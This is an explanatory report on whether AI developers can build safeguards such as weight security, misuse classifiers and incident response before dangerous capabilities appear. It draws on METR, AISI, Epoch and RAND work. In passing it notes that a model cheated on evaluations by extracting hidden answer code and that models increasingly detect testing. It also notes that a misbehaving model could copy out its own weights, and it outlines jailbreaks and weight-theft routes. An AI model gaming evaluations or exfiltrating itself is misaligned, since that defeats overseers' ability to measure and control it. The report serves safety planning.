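# Lead times for building AI safeguards and the speed at which dangerous capabilities appear

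## What the timing problem is

The timing problem is that companies training the most capable AI models may need more time to build safeguards than dangerous capabilities take to appear. Safeguards take weeks to years to build, but a capability can appear between one model and the next, or partway through the training of a single model. The problem matters most for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into critical computer systems or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon.

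A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance of someone misusing or stealing a dangerous capability, or of a model using one unchecked, or that limits the damage when any of these happens. Its lead time is the time from the decision to build it until it works to the required standard. Whether a lead time is too long depends on when in a model's life the danger starts, which is earlier than most people assume.

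### The life of a model

A model begins with one very large training run, called pre-training, in which the developer feeds it text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with nominees from more than 30 countries. The run produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Once the developer saves a first copy of the weights, a thief can steal them, run the model without the developer's protections and undo its training to refuse dangerous requests.

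A developer that wants to keep material on pathogens out of the training data must remove it before the training run starts, since repeating a run is slow and expensive. Karnofsky makes this point in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) and adds that finding all the relevant data may be difficult.

Post-training follows the first large training run, which is called pre-training. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. It takes less computing power than pre-training, and Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement comes from it. A model can therefore gain a dangerous ability after pre-training, without another large run to alert anyone. After release, developers continue to fine-tune models, let them compute for longer before answering, and add software that lets them plan and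 use tools, so a test result may no longer describe the system a few months later.

A developer's own staff use a model before the public does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines this internal deployment as access for the developing organisation alone. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) found that it usually lasts weeks or months. OpenAI used and tested GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. It gave outside testers three weeks with GPT-5, though staff may have had that model for longer. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April.

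Every kind of harm is already possible at this stage. An employee can misuse the model, perhaps more easily than a customer could, because developers keep "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual refusals. An employee can also steal the weights, alone or for a foreign government. The model may have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, so a badly behaved one could sabotage research or try to copy out its own weights. Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier for outside hackers to steal than a released one, and possibly harder.

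Once a model is released, the public can also use it. If the developer keeps the weights and sells access through an app or a programming interface, it can monitor requests and block some of them. Anyone who wants to misuse the model then has to find a jailbreak, a way of prompting it past its refusals. Researchers have done this with changes as slight as putting a harmful request in the past tense. If the developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and nobody can recall it.

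After that, the ability spreads. Other developers build models that have it, the cost of reproducing it falls, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) lets others copy part of it without access to the weights. The first developer's safeguards then cover only some of the models that have the ability.

### Safeguards, thresholds and triggers

The lead times of three safeguards matter most. Weight security is everything that stops outsiders, insiders or the model itself from copying the weights. A misuse classifier is a separate model that checks requests and answers and blocks those that would help with a defined harm. Incident response is the staff, tools and rehearsed procedures a developer uses to detect, contain and fix problems.

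These safeguards all cost money and some annoy customers, so developers tie the stronger versions to a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which a model needs more protection. Karnofsky's example involves a malicious person with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

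Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer must delay deployment or further development until specified safeguards are in place. Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects the capability next year and someone who expects it never can both accept the commitment, because the second person should expect it to require little more than testing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine of them.

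Establishing that a model has crossed a threshold is much harder than defining the threshold. A conclusive test would be to give amateurs a laboratory and the model and see whether they build a biological weapon, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, but such studies are expensive and slow, so most testing relies on questions and tasks that are easier than the real thing. A model that does badly on these very likely cannot do the real task, but a good result shows only that the developer can no longer rule the capability out.

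A test result that suggests a model lacks a dangerous capability can be misleading. The model may look weak because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too few tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. The detection lag is the time between when a model has a capability and when its developer establishes that it does. Expensive, careful studies give more trustworthy answers but lengthen the lag.

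A great deal then depends on which piece of evidence starts the duty. Under a confirmed trigger, the duty to have a safeguard begins only once testing shows that the model has crossed the threshold. Under an early trigger it begins sooner, on weaker evidence:

- **A warning score.** The developer sets the alarm below the threshold, so that a model which comes near it sets off the duty.
- **A forecast.** OpenAI's policy, as excerpted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for extra safeguards on models that "have reached or are forecasted to reach" its highest level.
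- **A failure to rule the capability out.** Several developers applied stronger safeguards to new models on this basis in 2025.

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, proposes "precursory capabilities" as another kind of early trigger. These are the component skills a model must have before it can do the dangerous thing. Pistillo raises the objection that experts understand capabilities too poorly to agree on a list and that an international standard usually takes about three years, and answers that companies could begin with the parts they already agree on. Because a skill can be necessary for a dangerous act without being sufficient for it, this trigger will fire for some models that never become dangerous, a problem that all early triggers share in some form.

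### The argument and the replies to it

The case against relying on confirmed triggers is short:

1. Safeguards have long lead times.
2. Dangerous capabilities can appear in less time than that.
3. Testing confirms a capability late, after the model already has it.
4. Therefore a duty that starts at confirmation leaves a period of exposure, in which the model has the capability and the safeguard does not yet work.

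If the developer does nothing until a capability is confirmed, the first premise is almost enough by itself to establish the problem. Any lead time leaves a gap, even with instant detection, and the third premise only makes it longer. The second premise is meant to rule out the optimistic answer that everyone will see the capability coming and start work unprompted. If abilities grew gradually over many model generations, confirming a modest one would give ample warning of a more severe one later.

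The argument also assumes that the developer starts work on safeguards only when required to, and that the model stays in use during that work. Neither has to be true. Anthropic has said that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time, so at least one company began before it had crossed any threshold that required it to.

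Holding the model back removes the second assumption. If nobody can use the model until the safeguards work, a long lead time costs the developer revenue but exposes the public to little risk. The if-then commitment already includes this promise, and METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Anthropic did something like it in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release. But an unreleased model still has weights that could be stolen, and staff still use it. Karnofsky's example commitment therefore says that a developer that cannot meet the security standard should not even store the model.

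A second reply is to build safeguards faster, which disputes the first premise. Lead times depend partly on money and staff, and perhaps increasingly on how much of the work AI models can do. How much they can be shortened depends on why a particular safeguard is slow to build. A company can hire engineers quickly, but some safeguards require a discovery that it can't schedule. For example, in 2024 Karnofsky described getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably, without refusing nearly everything, as an open problem that might not be solved within any particular timeframe.

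The last reply accepts that the gap exists but holds that closing it isn't worth the effort. Many feared capabilities never arrive, or do less harm than people expected, so a developer that prepares for all of them will waste a lot of effort. It may also settle on the wrong measures. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench interventions that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The reply depends on the missed cases being rare or mild, since a single severe one could outweigh the effort saved on many others.

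### Collingridge's dilemma

The problem is older than AI. Its best-known statement is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British scholar of technology David Collingridge. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his argument that early in a technology's life, when society can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars worked and how drivers used them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, whole economies were built around the car.

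Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, so he advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply. He regarded long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure as signs that a technology's mistakes would be hard to find or expensive to correct. Some safeguards share these traits, which makes his advice awkward for anyone who wants safeguards early. Defences against a foreign intelligence service, for example, are slow and expensive to build, and a developer that misjudges the need for them can't get the money back.

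Croy objects that predictability is a matter of degree. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the car. Croy also doubts that flexibility is always worthwhile, since the errors it protects against may be minor or rare. Capability thresholds are somewhere between the two cars in predictability. Developers have described what they fear in some detail, which is more than anyone managed in 1908, but they don't know when a model will cross a threshold or whether their current model already has.

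Society has controlled past technologies better than the strictest form of the dilemma implies. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article covering some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, describes a common pattern in which rules lag behind a technology and then catch up. Millions of dirty cars, for example, were on the road before anyone began cleaning them up. The article considers this lag tolerable only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. In nuclear power and civil aviation, a rare failure can be catastrophic. These industries did well instead because competent organisations ran a limited number of sites or highly standardised equipment, and engineers built in several layers of protection from the start.

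General-purpose AI fits one of the article's harder categories, technologies with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities. But while a few companies hold a new model in their own data centres, it shares some of the features that made reactors and airliners controllable. It loses those features once someone publishes or steals the weights, and a safeguard the developer finishes a year later has no effect on the copies.

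## How fast dangerous capabilities rise

Researchers have found that in both programming and hacking, the length of the tasks that leading models can complete has recently doubled every four to five months. There is much less evidence on how quickly models are improving at biology. The tests are also becoming too easy for the newest models, so the most recent figures are the least certain.

### Task length in programming and hacking

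The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

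Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and k is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has an even chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do.

The best model's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). METR's fit for the period after 2023 gives a shorter doubling time of 129 days (95 per cent confidence interval 104 to 158), according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*.

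The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to hacking. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, each task requires a model to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained target system. The task lengths come from timing human experts on over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. AISI measures the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than 50 per cent. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the figure between 4.1 and 5.0.

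| Measure | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR, software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| METR, software tasks, after 2023 | 129 days (104 to 158) | 7 times (5 to 11) |
| AISI, hacking tasks, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, hacking tasks, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

At the rate of progress METR has recently measured, if the best model today can complete a one-hour task, the best model a year from now will be able to complete a seven-hour one.

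The doubling time is more reliable than any one model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human task-completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

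The data is weakest for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. It estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

Cheating also makes a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

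How much improvement a doubling of the time horizon represents depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons overstated how much the models had improved.

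In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement to its tests, as described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker on tasks whose answers couldn't be checked automatically. AI models also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful.

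### The jump with Claude Mythos Preview

Two models released in spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at all six AISI tasks longer than eight hours, so those tasks could no longer measure the limit of its ability.

AISI also has models attempt whole attacks on two simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. Mythos Preview finished the first, a 32-step attack called "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thought it was too early to tell whether the two models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

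*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated how far two new models were ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. A developer that had scheduled its safeguards to match the trend would have been about seven months late for Mythos Preview.

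This result is mostly about exploiting software flaws, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Epoch was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch thought the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

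### Why a high score is not a danger

Scores on tests of general ability have risen quickly too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That was five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about four months' progress at the usual rate. Small gaps on the index deserve some caution, though, because reported scores for the same model can differ. The newsletter put Astra at 169, while Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put it at 166.

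Scores rose faster still on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70 per cent on the standard setup and Fable 5.2 had reached 79 per cent.

A fast rise in scores on these puzzles shows that models are getting better at learning new things, which might help with an attack, but it doesn't show that they can carry one out. Even AISI's cyber ranges, which are much closer to real attacks, are small networks with no active defenders, and the model starts with access to them. Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*: AI ability has no natural unit, so a small rise in a score may reflect a large gain in what a model can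 do, or the reverse.

Scores also tend to overstate how well models do ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Extrapolating METR's measure to September 2026 gives a task length of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent success. OpenAI's internal figure was 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Naam compared real work with an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

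Real-world performance is still rising, however. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

I would not take much comfort from the gap where hacking is concerned.

An exploit either works or it doesn't, which makes hacking more like a benchmark task than office work. An attacker can also try many times and needs to succeed only once, so a model too unreliable to use for office work could still be dangerous.

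In biology, the useful evidence comes from people doing laboratory work rather than from exam scores. According to the technology news site DIGIT, AISI reported in 2025 that models were helping non-experts succeed at lab work they previously couldn't do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, found no clear benefit. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The pooled estimate was a 1.4-fold improvement, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 means the models may have helped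 quite a lot or not at all. A single trial also can't show how fast capabilities are rising, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### How a model improves after pre-training

A model fresh from pre-training is good at predicting text and not much else. Developers then make it more capable in several ways:

1. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempts a large number of problems, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful approaches more likely. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.
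2. **Tools.** The developer connects the model to software that lets it run code, search the web or use other programs. It can then test an idea and fix its mistakes.
3. **Longer reasoning.** The model works through more text before it answers, or makes more attempts.
4. **Better prompting.** Someone finds instructions that bring out an ability the model already had.

Only reinforcement learning changes the weights. Users can often do the other three themselves after release, without the developer knowing.

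Davidson and colleagues estimated the size of such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). For most of the techniques they surveyed, a developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power for training to get the same improvement, and for some, more than twenty times as much. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training run. These figures predate the large-scale use of reinforcement learning by developers.

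Newer evidence comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan compared models' pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any later training, with their scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

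| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher. If a point on Anthropic's index represents about as much progress as a point on Epoch's, the gap is roughly a year of progress, nearly all of it from after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training of the four but scored well below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

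AI models hack much better when they can reason for longer. AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. On its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects performance to keep improving beyond that. A developer that tests with a low token limit can therefore miss an ability that an attacker who allows more would find.

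Capability can also change between checkpoints, the saved copies of one model. AISI first tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, but a later one completed both cyber ranges. Epoch found that the early version was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, which was three months ahead of trend, while the April version was seven months ahead. So later work on a single model added about four months of normal progress.

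Most checkpoints probably differ by less. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data on Anthropic's models and picked out two pairs that looked like earlier and later versions of the same model. The models in each pair were less than two points apart, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's current pace.

### Computing power as an early warning

Computing power is an attractive warning sign because a developer knows before a training run starts how much it will use, but a model can advance the frontier while staying below a legal threshold. California's law on frontier AI uses 10^26 operations to define the models it covers. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer operations than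 that to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many were far below that figure.

A warning threshold of 10^26 operations could therefore have missed much of the progress of 2026. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains. As efficiency improves, developers can reach the same ability with smaller training runs, so a fixed threshold becomes less effective every year. Lowering it would help for a while but would also cover many harmless models. Outsiders can still learn something from how much computing power a company has, since research requires a lot of it, but the size of one training run is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

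Pre-training loss would be a better signal in one respect, because it accounts for efficiency gains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based on it. But it doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training, and Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Outsiders also can't compare companies' losses, because each company measures loss on its own private code, as The Rupture Brief reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

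### Progress at Anthropic is speeding up

These growth rates describe the past, and there is now some evidence that the pace has increased. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

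Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

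METR guessed that AI help with research was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. This is the least certain part of the assessment, and readers can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, the pace could keep rising as models improve, and a schedule based on last year's doubling time would be too slow.

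METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

Dangerous capabilities are easier to foresee if progress is smooth, and there is decent evidence that it is, on average. METR found that an exponential fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up towards infinity. In 2025 developers spent far more on reinforcement learning, and some observers thought this might produce a leap. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had considered it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour horizon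 by that August. Progress was faster than before, but there were no very large jumps.

Mythos Preview is the best evidence on the other side, though people disagree about how to interpret it. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that it was in line with the trend, given the model's greater size and the time since the last release, but also regards the renewed ability to build larger models as a break in the trend. For planning purposes, that break mostly supports the other side. dprkay suspects both a jump and a change of pace. A jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits METR's data quite well.

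Forecasters have also struggled to predict progress even when the trend held. In January 2026, when the leading model's time horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after its predecessor, and Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was much too conservative.

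Average performance can improve smoothly while the ability to complete a particular task appears suddenly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as "The Last Ones" does, and the model has one chance at each. If it succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time (0.9^32). At 98 per cent per step, it completes the attack 52 per cent of the time. Real attackers can retry some steps, which makes the change less abrupt, but the same sharp rise occurs in any task where one mistake ruins the result.

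METR's data show that a model's abilities can vary widely even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length and failed every time on another third. Someone who knew its exact horizon would still not have known which tasks it could do. A dangerous capability is often one particular task, such as breaking into a certain kind of network, so even a good forecast of average ability can be months off about when that capability will appear.

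## How long it takes to secure model weights

A developer can probably protect its model weights against most criminals within a couple of years. Protecting them against the most capable governments takes longer, and no developer appears to have done it. Much of the extra time goes on work that a company can't speed up by hiring engineers, such as the design of the chips it buys.

### Why theft can't be undone

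When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can block it and close the user's account, because the model runs on the developer's machines. A stolen copy runs on the thief's machines, so the developer can't update it or switch it off, and may not know it exists.

A thief who has the weights needs little else to use the model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, the thief would also need the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which they might be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

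Stealing the weights also defeats almost every other safeguard. Misuse classifiers and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they don't cover a stolen copy, and the thief can train away the model's refusals. Holding a model back from release achieves little once someone else has a copy. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data still helps somewhat, because the thief would have to train the model on it.

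In mid-2026 Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only by invitation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the document of that name, points out that the two have identical weights and differ only in their classifiers, which block more in Fable 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 with no classifiers.

In 2024, RAND knew of one clear leak of a leading model and a second that arguably counts. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral, and neither leak could be reversed.

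### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Some are ordinary, such as phishing for passwords or attacking outdated software. Few companies plan for others, such as picking up the faint signals that computers give off, or getting a spy hired. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 somewhere. Some are also cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a computer.

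RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, a log of access to sensitive files |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
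| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

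Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Careful password rules won't stop a bribed engineer, and an attacker can steal a forgotten second copy of the weights even if the first is well protected. So a developer reaches a security level only when the slowest measure that level requires is working.

RAND generally advises finishing one level before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. It makes an exception for a company that needs to move up several levels within a few years, which may have to start on the slow measures for the higher levels immediately. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers protecting the research methods behind a model, similarly advises companies that may one day need the top levels to plan buildings, staff vetting and supply chains now.

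In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It didn't believe a company could use the products then on sale to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It expected some of the work needed to reach SL5 to take years and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies.

Defenders have made some progress since then. SL5 now has a draft standard. Some AI chips can also protect data while processing it, which RAND's experts had overwhelmingly agreed was an important next step. But attackers have better tools too. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, concludes that AI agents can now carry out complex hacking tasks on their own. RAND based its levels on what attackers could do in 2024. If AI lets a criminal gang attack with the skill of a government team, a developer that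 has just finished SL3 may have to build more defenses to stop criminals.

### Software and procedures

The quickest improvements are new software and new rules. The best-documented case is ASL-3, the set of safeguards Anthropic first applied in May 2025, before it had established that its new model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company added. An employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. Company computers block programs that aren't on an approved list, and some changes to important code need extra reviewers.

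Most of these measures are standard practice at security-conscious companies, but they need people to run them. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that 5 to 10 per cent of employees would work on security. When it activated ASL-3, 5.2 per cent did, including people in related jobs.

Anthropic hasn't said how long each control took. It published its first policy on safeguards in September 2023, so about 20 months passed between the policy and the working system. Some of the work was older, since the company had written about two-person approval in July 2023. Some was unfinished in May 2025, when Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data "preliminary" and was still reducing exceptions to its controls. One to two years seems a reasonable estimate of the lead time for this kind of security, though it rests on one company that was already fairly careful.

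Even then, ASL-3 isn't meant to stop everyone who might steal the weights. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic and what the company calls sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch, which criticises developers' safety plans, reasonably objects that this probably describes a lot of employees. An outsider who hacks one of them gets the same access, so the exclusion also applies to many outsiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees, so ASL-3 falls short of it here.

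### Limiting how fast data can leave

Anthropic's least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are so large that a slow enough connection makes stealing them impractical, even for someone who has already broken in. The time a theft would take is:

days = size of the weights / (permitted rate × 86,400)

The rate is in bytes per second, and there are 86,400 seconds in a day. Here is an invented example for weights that take up 2 terabytes:

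| Permitted rate | Time to copy the weights |
| --- | --- |
| 1.25 gigabytes per second (a fast office connection) | 27 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days |

A real thief might steal the weights faster by storing each number less precisely, which makes the file smaller but usually makes the model somewhat worse. If the thief could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, the 23-day theft would take about six days.

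The limit also has to leave room for the model's legitimate answers. At 4 bytes per token, 1 megabyte per second would carry 5,000 conversations at 50 tokens a second each, which might be enough for a company's own staff. A public service with a million conversations at once would need 200 megabytes per second. A thief who used 1 per cent of that, to avoid notice, could copy the full 2 terabytes in about 12 days.

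This may explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and had almost no downside, while others thought they were ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. The limits suit a model that only staff use much better than one open to the public.

A limit only slows a theft. If the theft takes 23 days, someone has to notice it within that time to stop it, but RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. If it takes 231 days, the thief may still get everything, but the model will be more than seven months old by then. The limit also doesn't protect the research methods behind the model, which, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, can leak in a conversation.

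Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems, and why, before it could restrict the flow. That work presumably took longer than choosing a rate limit.

### Buildings, networks, chips and staff

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, brings together engineers from AI companies, data centre operators and government security specialists. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, a budget of up to $1 billion, years to work and knowledge well ahead of anything public. The standard doesn't give a separate lead time for each measure, but the reasons for the delays are fairly clear.

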